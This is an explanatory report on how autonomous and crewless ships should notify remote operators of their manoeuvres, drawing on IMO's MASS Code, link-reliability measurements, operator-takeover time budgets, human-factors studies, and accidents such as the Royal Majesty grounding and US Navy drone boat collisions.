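Regular checks by a person can catch some of what the alerts miss. The Alliance for Coastal Technologies, an American group, describes three levels of supervision in the 2015 report of a workshop on autonomous surface vehicles. Someone watches an "attended" vessel continuously, which requires constant data from it. The operator of a "monitored" vessel does other work but checks the vessel at regular intervals. An "independent" vessel gets only a periodic review, and its operator relies largely on warnings and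 alarms. Even an independent vessel sends alarms about faults and events in which it needs help, so it isn't silent in the sense of level 5 on the British scale.

**Delayed summaries** suit this kind of review. The ship stores its routine reports and sends them together, perhaps every half hour. From one line of the summary, the northbound ship's operator would learn that the ship had turned 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind another vessel and had resumed its heading seven minutes later. A summary can't help anyone stop a turn, but it can show a pattern, such as the same turn starting and stopping six times, that an operator might miss in separate messages mixed with those from other ships.

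At level 3, called "delegated" on the British and European scales, the ship reports what it intends to do and the operator has time to veto it. The operator may also change the details of the proposed turn or redirect the ship, according to the European Defence Agency.

If the northbound ship allowed two minutes for a veto before its 30-degree turn, it would pass about 2.2 miles from the other vessel instead of 2.3. Under the invented emergency rule from the earlier table, however, the ship acts when another vessel will come within 0.3 miles in under four minutes, so a two-minute wait would take up at least half of the time available. A veto therefore works well for routine turns, which operators seldom need to stop, but badly for emergencies.

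When the link is unreliable, letting operators veto a turn is safer than requiring their permission, because a ship that gets no reply still turns instead of staying on a course that may lead to a collision.

A ship can combine these designs. It could show routine turns on a status display and in a summary, raise an alert for a turn beyond the limits of the voyage plan, and sound an alarm as it begins an emergency manoeuvre.

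### How good are the links?

Delay is a smaller problem than one might expect. *FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) reports four months of delay measurements from a research vessel in the Kiel Fjord in Germany, which carried a Starlink terminal and routers for two 5G mobile networks. The table shows round-trip delays in milliseconds. The 99th percentile is the delay that only 1 per cent of measurements exceeded.

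| Link | Median, moving | 99th percentile, moving | Median, in port | 99th percentile, in port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 | 82 | 55 | 107 |
| 5G (Vodafone) | 41 | 1,376 | 38 | 118 |
| 5G (Deutsche Telekom) | 38 | 450 | 42 | 185 |

The mobile networks were slightly faster in typical conditions but much less consistent while the vessel was moving, because their performance fell as it moved away from the base stations. Even so, a ship doing 12 knots covers only about 8.5 metres in 1,376 milliseconds. That delay could matter to someone steering the ship by joystick next to a quay, but not to someone reading a notice that it has begun a seven-minute detour.

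The moving vessel could upload about 36 megabits a second on average over Starlink, enough for thousands of short messages. Denizer and colleagues had aimed for 50, to carry video from several high-definition cameras, and concluded that video sent over Starlink would need to adapt its quality to the connection.

Outages are more serious than delay. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports 44 outages in 83.5 hours on the Utopia of the Seas near the Bahamas, and 364 in 131.7 hours, or about one every 22 minutes, on the Silver Muse in the Adriatic. Most lasted about a second or less. An obstructed view of the sky caused 84 of the Silver Muse's outages, mostly while the ship was berthed beside a bridge in Dubrovnik. One outage there lasted about six seconds and ended only when the terminal made its next scheduled switch to another satellite.

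A ship's own network can also delay messages. On the Utopia of the Seas, the satellite terminal recorded a median delay of 21 milliseconds, but 5 per cent of the measurements from a passenger's cabin exceeded 110 milliseconds. Zhao and colleagues suspect that other passengers' traffic was slowing the ship's Wi-Fi and internal network. On a crewless cargo ship, cameras and control systems may also have to share a network.

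Starlink advertises an average uptime of more than 99.9 per cent, according to Futurism's *Hefty Payload*. That would still allow nearly nine hours of downtime a year. An operator would hardly notice this if it came in one-second gaps, but outages can last much longer. In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen of the US Navy's crewless boats floating off California and halted a test for almost an hour, Marine Link reports. A cargo ship doing 12 knots would cover nearly 12 nautical miles in that time.

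An outage of this kind affects every ship that depends on the same service. Under the Code, an abnormal situation involving more than one ship should count as an alarm. The preference for one alert per situation suggests that an operator with four ships should get a single alarm about the network rather than a separate one for each ship.

### What the ship does when the link fails

A ship shouldn't enter a fallback state every time it loses contact for a second. Under the European Defence Agency's guide, a vessel should enter a safe state only when contact has been lost for longer than a preset time, which the operator can adjust to the circumstances. With a limit of one second, a ship with a link like the Silver Muse's could stop several times a day. With a limit of one minute, it would ignore nearly all of these outages, but at 12 knots it would cover a fifth of a mile before responding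 to a longer one.

IMO sets no time limit for responding to a lost link. It wants owners to set requirements for the link in each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation, check the link against them, and have the ship enter a fallback state "when necessary". If a person is steering remotely, the ship might need to do so within seconds. A lost link needn't interrupt the voyage if the software is avoiding collisions by itself and the envelope allows the ship to continue without contact. Such a ship is less vulnerable to an outage, but it can't call for help during one.

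The concept of operations should state the order in which the ship sends data when the link is slow but still working, so that a flag state can check where messages about manoeuvres rank. These messages are so small that sending them before camera pictures would delay the pictures very little.

Delayed messages also need a timestamp. An operator who reads "turning to starboard" 20 minutes late might think the turn has just begun. The European Defence Agency lists ageing data among the problems that designers of control stations should address. A frozen display is especially misleading because the ship can appear to be holding a steady course. The connection display that IMO recommends would help. The ship could also send a short "heartbeat" message every few seconds, so that operators would know something had failed if the messages stopped.

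*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a concept paper from a Norwegian research project, suggests running a copy of the ship's software in the control centre. During a short loss of contact, the operator could watch the copy and assume the ship was doing the same. This should work for a few seconds. After several minutes, the ship may have detected a vessel that the copy has no data about, and the two could be on different courses. The paper also proposes a display that appears automatically with an alarm and helps the operator catch up.

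### Cutting off a compromised control centre

Sometimes the link works but the ship shouldn't use it. If attackers take over a control centre, they can send the ship false commands. IMO wants owners to have a way to detect such a breach early and a separate mechanism to isolate the centre and shut down its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can communicate with a secure centre, unless another location can take control. It may reconnect to the original centre only after someone has confirmed that the centre is secure.

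Until another location takes over, the ship acts unobserved. If another vessel drifts towards it while it is holding position, the software may have to move the ship with nobody it can safely notify. A message to the isolated centre wouldn't get through, and if it did, the attackers could read it or hide it from the staff. If nobody is aboard, the master may be in the same centre and lose contact too, even though IMO wants the master to have the means to intervene in every mode of operation.

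A second centre could shorten the time a ship spends in its fallback state, which is one advantage of the mobile centre that Japan's autonomous ships have. Without a second centre, the ship has to stay in that state until secure communication returns, and nobody can predict how long that will take. A ship at anchor might wait for days, but one holding position with its thrusters would eventually run out of fuel.

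Detection can also go wrong. A false alarm would cut the ship off from operators who were doing their jobs properly, and a missed attack would leave the attackers in control.

### Signals to other ships

A ship that sends its operator no messages must still signal to other vessels. The Code gives it no privileges over conventional ships.

Rule 34 of COLREG requires a powered vessel that is in sight of another to sound its whistle when it manoeuvres under the rules. One short blast means it is turning to starboard, two that it is turning to port, and three that its engines are running astern. The vessel may add flashes of light in the same pattern. The northbound ship's software must therefore sound one short blast when it starts the turn, so sending the operator a message at the same moment would take little extra work.

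The other vessel's crew wouldn't hear the blast, because the two ships are more than 6 miles apart when the turn begins and the whistle of a ship between 75 and 200 metres long typically carries about 1.5 miles. The crew would have to notice the turn on radar or through AIS, which transmits the ship's new heading but not its reason for turning. At night they could also see the ship's two white masthead lights move closer together as it turned towards them. In fog, when ships are out of sight of one another, the whistle signals for turns don't apply, and the regular fog signals don't show which way a ship is turning.

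A ship that can't manoeuvre because of a breakdown has to show two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. On a conventional ship, a sailor hoists the balls. The European Defence Agency expects unmanned vessels to display all the required lights and shapes, so a crewless ship needs a mechanism to hoist the balls. The agency also recommends that operators consider warning other ships in advance through AIS, notices to mariners and NAVTEX, a service that broadcasts safety information as text.

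Other ships also send signals, such as the five or more short blasts a crew sounds when it doubts whether another ship is doing enough to avoid a collision. A crewless ship needs microphones to pick these up, and the European Defence Agency wants sound to travel both ways between the ship and its control station so that someone can respond.

Crews also call each other by radio, and IMO wants remote operators to be able to speak through the ship's own equipment. Suppose an officer on the other vessel calls the northbound ship to ask what it will do. The operator ashore, unaware that the ship has begun to turn, says it will keep its course. The officer might then turn the other vessel based on this wrong answer. A status display could prevent this, but only if the operator checked it before replying.

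## Whether an uninformed operator can take over in time

An operator who doesn't know that a ship is turning may still have to take control of it, for example if the software hasn't detected a small boat on the new heading. Under the MASS Code, people should be ready to take over at any moment. Whether they can act in time depends on how soon the danger will arrive and how long they need to find out what the ship is doing.

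### What IMO expects of people

IMO wants the crew and remote operators who manage a ship to be able to understand its systems' outputs, verify the systems' decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override if required. IMO reasons that running a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so these people should "always be able and prepared" to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task".

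Nobody could meet that last condition literally, since every change of control carries some risk. A more practical provision calls for "ample time and sufficient information" so that people can work out what is happening, assume responsibility and exercise control. Under the software chapter, they should also be able to take over quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption. None of these provisions gives a figure in seconds or minutes.

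The override for the navigation system should be simple to operate, work independently of that system, and let a person take control immediately. If it isn't independent, a crashed navigation computer might block the override command. But if nobody is aboard, the command has to travel over the communications link, so the operator can't override the system during an outage.

An operator can also take control of the rudder without knowing about the traffic. Suppose the northbound ship's operator glances at the chart one minute into the avoidance turn and sees the ship 30 degrees off its planned heading. She has had no message and hasn't noticed the other vessel, so she assumes there is a fault, overrides the software and steers north again. The override works as IMO intends, but she has used it to undo a correct manoeuvre, and the ships will now pass 0.8 miles apart instead of about 1.3. They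 won't collide, but the other vessel's crew has seen a ship begin a clear turn and then reverse it.

A ship at level 5, the top of the British scale, starts functions without notifying anyone, but IMO expects people to be constantly ready to take over. A ship can satisfy both conditions only if its operator can learn enough after the need to take over arises. It could make routine turns all day without sending a message, then alert the operator early and describe the situation clearly whenever it needed help. This works for problems the software detects, but if the software misses its own mistake, the operator gets no alert and has to notice the mistake herself.

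### The time available and the time a person needs

Rødseth and colleagues deal with the first case, in which the software recognises the problem. Under their rule, described earlier, the time the automation can keep the ship safe unaided (T<sub>DL</sub>) must exceed the time a person could need to respond (T<sub>MR</sub>).

Rødseth had published an earlier version in 2018, in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. It used a single time, T<sub>OCL</sub>, the longest that the ship would wait for an operator before starting a fallback action. The software also had to look ahead to every situation that it might soon reach and couldn't handle alone, and the ship had to be able to stay safe in each one for longer than T<sub>OCL</sub>. The later version separates the time the ship can give the operator from the time the operator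 needs, so a designer can see which to change.

The right combination of people and software can change during a voyage. In an example from Rødseth and colleagues, the bridge might be empty on a calm night but need someone at the controls throughout a port visit.

T<sub>MR</sub> includes the time a person needs to understand the situation. An operator who has followed the ship's last few turns already understands part of it, while one who has received no messages has to work out all of it. Withholding messages therefore probably lengthens T<sub>MR</sub>, so a designer who withholds them should allow for a longer T<sub>DL</sub>.

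The comparison assumes that the software alerts the operator. If it doesn't, because it hasn't recognised its own mistake, she can prevent an accident only if:

time until the accident > link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + time for the ship to turn clear

### A time budget for a missed boat

Suppose the northbound ship has just turned 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind the other vessel. A small fishing boat is stopped one mile ahead on the new heading. It isn't transmitting on AIS and the radar hasn't detected it, but the cameras show it. At 12 knots, the ship will reach the boat in five minutes, before the software is due to turn the ship back north.

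The operator looks after four ships and checks each for one minute in turn. If the northbound ship sends a message when it turns, she looks at its pictures within 10 seconds. If it sends nothing, she might notice the turn immediately because she is already checking that ship, or she might not get back to it for up to three minutes. If the turn is equally likely at any point in her round, the average wait is about 68 seconds.

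The table assumes a link delay of 2 seconds, which is longer than nearly all the delays measured in the Kiel Fjord. It also assumes that the operator takes one minute to understand the situation and decide what to do, in line with Rødseth and colleagues' rough figure for someone who is awake but doing another task. The two minutes for turning clear are also an assumption, and the actual time would vary greatly with the ship.

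| Step | Ship reports its turn (seconds) | Silent ship, average wait (seconds) | Silent ship, longest wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link delay | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noticing | 10 | 68 | 180 |
| Understanding | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Deciding | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ship turns clear | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 192 | 250 | 362 |
| Left out of 300 | 108 | 50 | 62 too late |

With these figures, an operator who isn't notified of the turn must notice it within 118 seconds to take over in time, and she fails to do so in about a quarter of cases.

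The message helps only because it prompts the operator to look. It would report that the ship was turning to pass behind another vessel, but wouldn't mention the fishing boat, which the software hasn't detected. If she gets 24 such messages an hour and has learned to dismiss them, she is no better off than if the ship had sent nothing.

The ship's turning time is the largest item in the first two columns, and notifying the operator doesn't shorten it. If the ship needed four minutes to turn clear, even the operator who received a message would be 12 seconds too late. Stopping might be worse, since a loaded cargo ship usually needs many minutes to stop.

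### How long captains take

Captains on conventional ships face a similar problem when an officer calls them to the bridge. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (September 2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treat such a ship as autonomous from the captain's point of view, because it runs without the captain until someone calls. They surveyed 47 master mariners online, 38 of whom had been called to the bridge in an emergency.

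On average, the captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. More experienced captains didn't give shorter estimates.

The captains also recalled their most stressful and most recent calls. They took 3.1 minutes on average to respond to the most stressful call and had 8.1 minutes available. For the most recent, they took 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 available. They seem to have responded at about the same speed regardless of urgency, presumably because they couldn't judge how urgent a call was until they arrived.

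A designer has to plan for slow responses as well as average ones, even though the five-minute gap between the averages looks comfortable. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency. At 18 knots, a typical speed for a container ship, the ship would travel 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

Of the 37 captains in the survey who answered about their most stressful call, 27 considered the officer's handover effective. Only 18 considered the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 found them ineffective. This is a bad sign for crewless ships, which have no officer on the bridge to explain what has happened.

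These figures come from memory, and Wróbel and colleagues don't regard 47 captains as a representative sample. The times also include getting to the bridge, while a remote operator would probably be sitting close to the controls. Wróbel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people already in the control room need around 20 seconds or more to take over safely. The minute allowed in the time budget is therefore plausible for an operator looking after other ships, but the research doesn't establish it.

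### Experiments with remote operators

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology asked 32 people to remotely supervise simulated vessels and intervene when necessary. According to Veitch's dataset, the vessels were autonomous ferries and the participants were expert navigators and video game players.

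The researchers varied five factors, each with two settings:

| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group excelled over the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | It affected boredom, but had only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | 1 or 3 | People performed worse with 3 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | People performed worse with 20 seconds |
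| Decision support | Available or not | People performed worse without it |

Each participant intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the event and take over. The second task is much closer to supervising a ship that does not notify its operator and has made a mistake it has not detected.

All participants did the tasks in the same order, so by the second task they had practised once and had good reason to expect trouble. This probably made the unannounced event easier to handle than it would be in a real control room, so the experiment can't show how much difference an alert makes.

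The number of participants is another limitation. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, so there may have been only one person for each. Each factor would then split the participants into two groups of 16, which is enough to detect a large effect. Comparisons between particular combinations would involve fewer people.

Veitch, Alsos and Cheng reported in a 2023 preprint that longer monitoring affected performance when combined with time pressure. In the published paper, which has the same title, they emphasise that the effects were minor. An uninformed operator could easily have little time to act after a long quiet period, so the combined effect should be tested in a larger experiment.

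### How far the results carry over

A simulator suits this kind of research fairly well because a remote operator works from screens anyway. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton, points out that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have aboard and depend more on technology. They can't feel the ship heel as it turns, for example, so a simulator without this movement is more realistic for a control room ashore than for a ship's bridge.

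Long waits are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Participants expect something to happen, whereas a real operator might watch for weeks without having to intervene. Half an hour of monitoring is also short compared with a night shift, so minor effects after 30 minutes don't show that attention will hold up for several hours. The IMO wants watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive but doesn't specify how.

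The critical periods of 20 and 60 seconds also fit a ferry close to other traffic better than a cargo ship in open water. The cargo ship's operator will often have several minutes, though she may also have a less familiar ship, a poor link or a manoeuvre that began before she looked. The findings that people do worse with more vessels, less time and no decision support probably apply to real watches, but the size of each effect may be quite different.

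Better workstations may help operators take over in time. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes one called Prometheus, which NTNU researchers developed through seven rounds of design and presented in 2025. Alsos, who worked on it, says remote operation is about "creating presence" as well as transmitting information.

In the missed-boat example, decision support won't show the boat either if it uses the same list of tracks as the navigation software. It could make things worse by showing a clear path ahead. The operator needs the camera pictures, or another source that doesn't depend on the software having detected the boat.

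### One operator, several ships

The more ships an operator supervises, the longer she takes to notice an unannounced turn. The next table changes only the number of ships and keeps the time budget's other assumptions, including one minute to check each ship.

| Ships per operator | Longest wait before she checks a ship (minutes) | How often she is too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Never |
| 3 | 2 | 1% |
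| 4 | 3 | 26% |
| 6 | 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 9 | 70% |

These percentages apply only to the hypothetical boat, and most avoidance turns have no boat in the way. They do show how quickly the protection can disappear. Adding a fourth ship matters so much because it pushes the longest wait well past the 118 seconds the operator can spare. She could check each ship for 30 seconds instead of a minute, but she would be less likely to spot a small boat.

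IMO doesn't set a maximum number of ships per operator. It wants each ship's control centre to have a document stating the minimum crew needed to operate that ship safely. A centre that runs several ships also needs a plan for dividing watches and other duties among them, and every flag state that issued one of those documents has to approve the plan. When a centre adds a second ship, it may have to review the assumptions behind its approval for the first. A flag state could use this process to ask how long each ship might go unobserved.

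IMO's Code also sets no limit on how many ships one master can have, although each ship should have exactly one master at a time. According to *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, individual masters might oversee several vessels from a control centre and intervene if a navigation system makes a wrong decision.

An emergency on one ship also affects the others its operator supervises. When an emergency alarm goes off, IMO wants "dedicated human operators", including the master, to be able to take control until the emergency is over. If an operator supervising four ships has to focus on one, somebody else has to watch the other three. IMO wants people to have enough time to become familiar with a ship before they take responsibility for a watch, which is hard to provide during an emergency. If the three ships don't report their manoeuvres, the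 colleague who takes them over has to work out what each ship is doing from its display or log instead of from recent messages.

### Should the ship make itself safe instead?

In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) argue that designers of highly automated warships shouldn't rely on a person to take over at short notice. They start with cars that drive themselves while a driver monitors them. The automation is likely to fail suddenly and in a complicated situation. The driver, who hasn't been following events, then has to take over when doing so is hardest.

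They consider a planned handover more practical for cars, because a car can detect that it is nearing the end of a suitable road and pull over if the driver isn't ready. On a warship, battle damage could force a handover with no warning, so they advise against relying on planned handovers too, where possible. A cargo ship is closer to the car because its handover can be planned for before it enters a port, although an unexpected fault could still force one without warning.

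Frizell and Weir also note that automation saves the operator little effort if it can work alone only briefly, but leaves her with little experience of the job if it works alone most of the time. She may then have to take over a task she rarely performs, in conditions the software couldn't handle. Drills would help, and IMO wants them to include remote operators where appropriate.

On this view, the ship should enter a safe state by itself instead of waiting for a person. This is clearly better when the software recognises the fault. If the radar fails, the ship can start slowing down within seconds, while the operator would need about a minute to understand the problem. The ship can also act when its link to the operator is down.

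An automatic slowdown or stop doesn't help with the missed fishing boat, because the software calculates that the way ahead is clear. Without a person or an independent detection system, the ship would reach the boat in five minutes. Under the time budget's assumptions, an uninformed operator supervising four ships would prevent the accident about three times out of four, provided that she spotted the boat whenever she looked. She isn't reliable enough to be the only protection, but removing her would make the ship less safe.

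*Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), Veitch's doctoral thesis, recommends moving away from the idea of "full autonomy" and designing systems in which people and software work as a team. The time budget suggests one way to divide the work. Software should handle any danger that could arrive before a person could respond, and designers shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard against it. People can handle slower problems, including mistakes the software can't detect, if they have enough information to notice them. For undetected mistakes that develop quickly, designers need to provide a second, independent way of detecting obstacles.

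A ship that makes itself safe will usually still need a person later. Rødseth's 2018 paper distinguishes between conditions a ship may recover from and last-resort ones, such as dropping anchor or shutting down the engines. A ship should be able to remain in a last-resort condition until help arrives, but would normally need an operator to get it out. The operator would then have to work out why the ship had stopped. She could spend ten minutes reading its log if it was securely anchored away from traffic, but might not have that long if it was drifting in a shipping lane.

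## What accidents and sea trials show

In June 1995 the navigation equipment on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, changed how it calculated the ship's position. Nobody on the bridge noticed until the ship ran aground the next night. The ship had a full crew and wasn't autonomous, but the accident is an unusually well-documented case of officers not knowing what their equipment was doing. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

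### The Royal Majesty's one-second alarm

The ship left port just after noon on 9 June. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate didn't account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping like a wristwatch alarm for one second in total. Its small screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for the lack of a valid satellite position. The receiver also marked the data it was sending to the autopilot as invalid and closed an electronic switch that could have set off a louder alarm.

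None of these warnings had any effect. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, so the officers probably couldn't hear the chirp. They read coordinates off its screen every hour but didn't notice the letters. The installer hadn't connected an alarm to the switch. The autopilot came from a different manufacturer, whose designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send blanks, so they hadn't programmed the autopilot to check for the "invalid" marker. It steered by the estimated positions, and the map on the bridge showed the ship on its planned route.

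As a safeguard, the autopilot also made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched almost perfectly while the ship drifted away from both. On earlier voyages this alarm had usually sounded when GPS reception was poor, so the officers had come to rely on it instead of checking the receiver.

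The drift averaged only about half a knot, but by the second evening the ship was about 17 miles off its route. People then missed a series of signs.

| Time, 10 June | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A buoy appears on radar where the officer expects the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He doesn't confirm it by eye; it was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west |
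| 20:30 | A lookout reports a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts report high red lights | The officer on watch acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship at that position | The call conveys no urgency, and the ship keeps its course |
| 21:45 | The master asks whether the officer has seen the next buoy | The officer says he has, although he hasn't |
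| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veers | The officer switches to manual steering, and the master runs to the bridge |

The ship hit the shoal at 22:25. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB said the crew had failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, the whole voyage, but according to the ship's own records, the receiver was using dead reckoning for about 33 of those hours.

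Other equipment aboard could have exposed the error. A second receiver, using radio signals from stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, but nobody had been comparing the two receivers properly. The depth alarm would have sounded perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding if someone hadn't left it at zero, the setting for use in port. An automatic log of course and speed had recorded impossible headings since the first afternoon, but nobody used it until the investigation.

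The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. It described the technical fault as a "silent" failure. It wanted critical alarms to continue until someone silenced them, and bridge systems to compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differed.

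### From a crewed bridge to a control room

The Royal Majesty's receiver did signal what it was doing, but the officers knew no more than if it had sent nothing. On a crewless ship, a function that gave the same chirp might still have been rated level 4 (monitored) on the British scale instead of level 5 (autonomous). A flag state that asks whether a ship notifies its operator therefore also needs to ask where the message appears, how long it lasts and whether anyone has to acknowledge it.

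The safeguard that failed is just as relevant to crewless ships. Comparing two systems is useless if both depend on the same faulty information. Checking radar against AIS, as in the earlier example, avoids this problem because the two work differently, but comparing two programs that analyse the same camera picture would not.

The Royal Majesty accident is weaker evidence about routine avoidance turns. A cable came loose, and the autopilot followed its instructions using bad data; the equipment did not select a manoeuvre and fail to report it. The error also grew over more than a day, whereas the operator in the missed-boat example had five minutes. More frequent position checks would easily have saved the Royal Majesty, but they might do little for a ship that turns towards an undetected boat.

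The accident also doesn't show that more messages would have been enough. The officer on watch had several warnings from people standing a few metres away, but he trusted the map instead. A remote operator with a convincing map on her screen could do the same, and she would have no lookouts. She would see the red lights and the white water only if a camera picked them up while she was watching that ship. However, software that compared two independent receivers every second, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, would have caught the fault in the first few hours.

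### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

The US Navy had two accidents with small crewless boats off California in the summer of 2025. Far less is publicly known about them than about the Royal Majesty.

In the first incident, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy command responsible said a preliminary investigation had found "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The command halted the activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures.

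The statement doesn't identify the source of the command, and the Navy didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the cause was a person or a malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the command to a human participant. If a person sent it by mistake, the boat obeyed an order and the accident has little to do with autonomy, but if software sent it, a function started without warning the person most at risk.

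Either way, a notification would hardly have helped. People noticed the engine start because the boat was already moving, and a message sent at that moment would have left the captain only seconds to react. A lock that kept the engine off during towing would have helped much more.

The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported on 20 August 2025 that the boats were built by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that the stationary boat was Saronic's and the moving one was BlackSea's.

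Here people knew that something was wrong with the first boat, but this didn't keep the second one away. Reuters doesn't report whether the second boat had detected the obstacle or whether anyone tried to stop it, which an investigator would want to know first. If the boat had detected the obstacle, the fault lay in choosing or carrying out a manoeuvre, but otherwise there was no manoeuvre to notify its operators about.

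A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Those breakdowns resemble the Royal Majesty case, in which two manufacturers differed on how a receiver should signal bad data. But the Reuters account comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. After the second accident, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. Neither side has explained the pause, so it isn't good evidence that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

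### Japan's four ships and their crews

The largest body of commercial experience comes from the MEGURI2040 programme, which includes the milk carrier Hokuren Maru No. 2. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched it in 2020 and wants half of Japan's domestic coastal ships to be autonomous by 2040. All four ships in the current stage had passed government inspection by late March 2026, according to the foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

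| Ship | Type | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 942 gross tons | Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| Genbu | New container ship, 5,689 gross tons | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Lorry and trailer carrier, 11,413 gross tons | Kushiro to Hitachi | February 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 749 gross tons | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

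In August, The Nippon Foundation (2026) described all four as being in commercial service, with support from the two control centres ashore.

The foundation calls the technology "Level 4", a term it borrows from self-driving cars. It means that the ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The British scale uses level 4 differently, for ships that report each action to their operators. The Japanese term doesn't indicate whether a ship reports its actions.

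A ship described as "crewless" may still have a crew aboard. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) says that the Hokuren Maru No. 2 has begun "fully crewless operations". But when Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) announced the ferry's certificate in *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), it noted that, for now, such ships always carry a crew. The crew handles radio calls and watches for other vessels' lights and signal shapes, which are among the hardest tasks to do with nobody aboard.

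Genbu is the only one of the four ships designed from the start to be autonomous, but it sails with eight or nine people. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a drill aboard Genbu that tested whether the expected future crew of six could handle the first response to an engine-room fire.

Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the project, makes more modest claims than its publicity. In *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), an interview published by NYK, the shipping group where he has spent his career, he says the aim is an unmanned bridge with people still on the ship. The system isn't meant to run without human intervention all day, every day of the year. People can step in when traffic is heavy and the risk of collision rises sharply, or when the system becomes less stable. He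 expects the software to replace one of the two people on each watch on a typical coastal cargo ship.

A consortium in the programme has described how control might shift during a voyage. The DFFAS+ Consortium (2022) lists five states, and the ship moves between them according to the sea area and the conditions:

- **Full autonomous:** nobody takes part in manoeuvring.
- **Monitoring, mind on:** the ship navigates itself, but a person gives some thought to how the system is working.
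- **Monitoring with approval:** a person checks the system at times and approves its actions.
- **Track control:** a person has to follow the ship's functions and surroundings constantly.
- **Manual:** a person steers or sets the heading.

The third state is close to level 2 (directed) on the British scale. The first two could fit several levels, since their descriptions don't cover what information the ship sends to people.

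The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, which is battery-powered and designed to sail without a crew, entered service in 2022 with people aboard. Like two other Norwegian ships, Marit and the remotely operated Reach Remote 1, it provides little evidence about crewless ships that make their own decisions while their operators aren't watching.

### What "97 per cent autonomous" means

Operators usually summarise a trial by the share of time the software was in control. The best-known figure comes from the Suzaku, a 95-metre container ship. In February and March 2022, during the first stage of MEGURI2040, it sailed from Tokyo Bay to waters off the port of Matsusaka and back. The Nippon.com article *Captainless Container Ship Navigates Tokyo Bay in World First* gives 97.4 per cent for the ship's automated collision avoidance and says the crew used the manual override "on a few occasions".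 Riviera's *The incident-free, 790-km autonomous voyage set sail from Tokyo Bay* gives 99 per cent for full autonomy.

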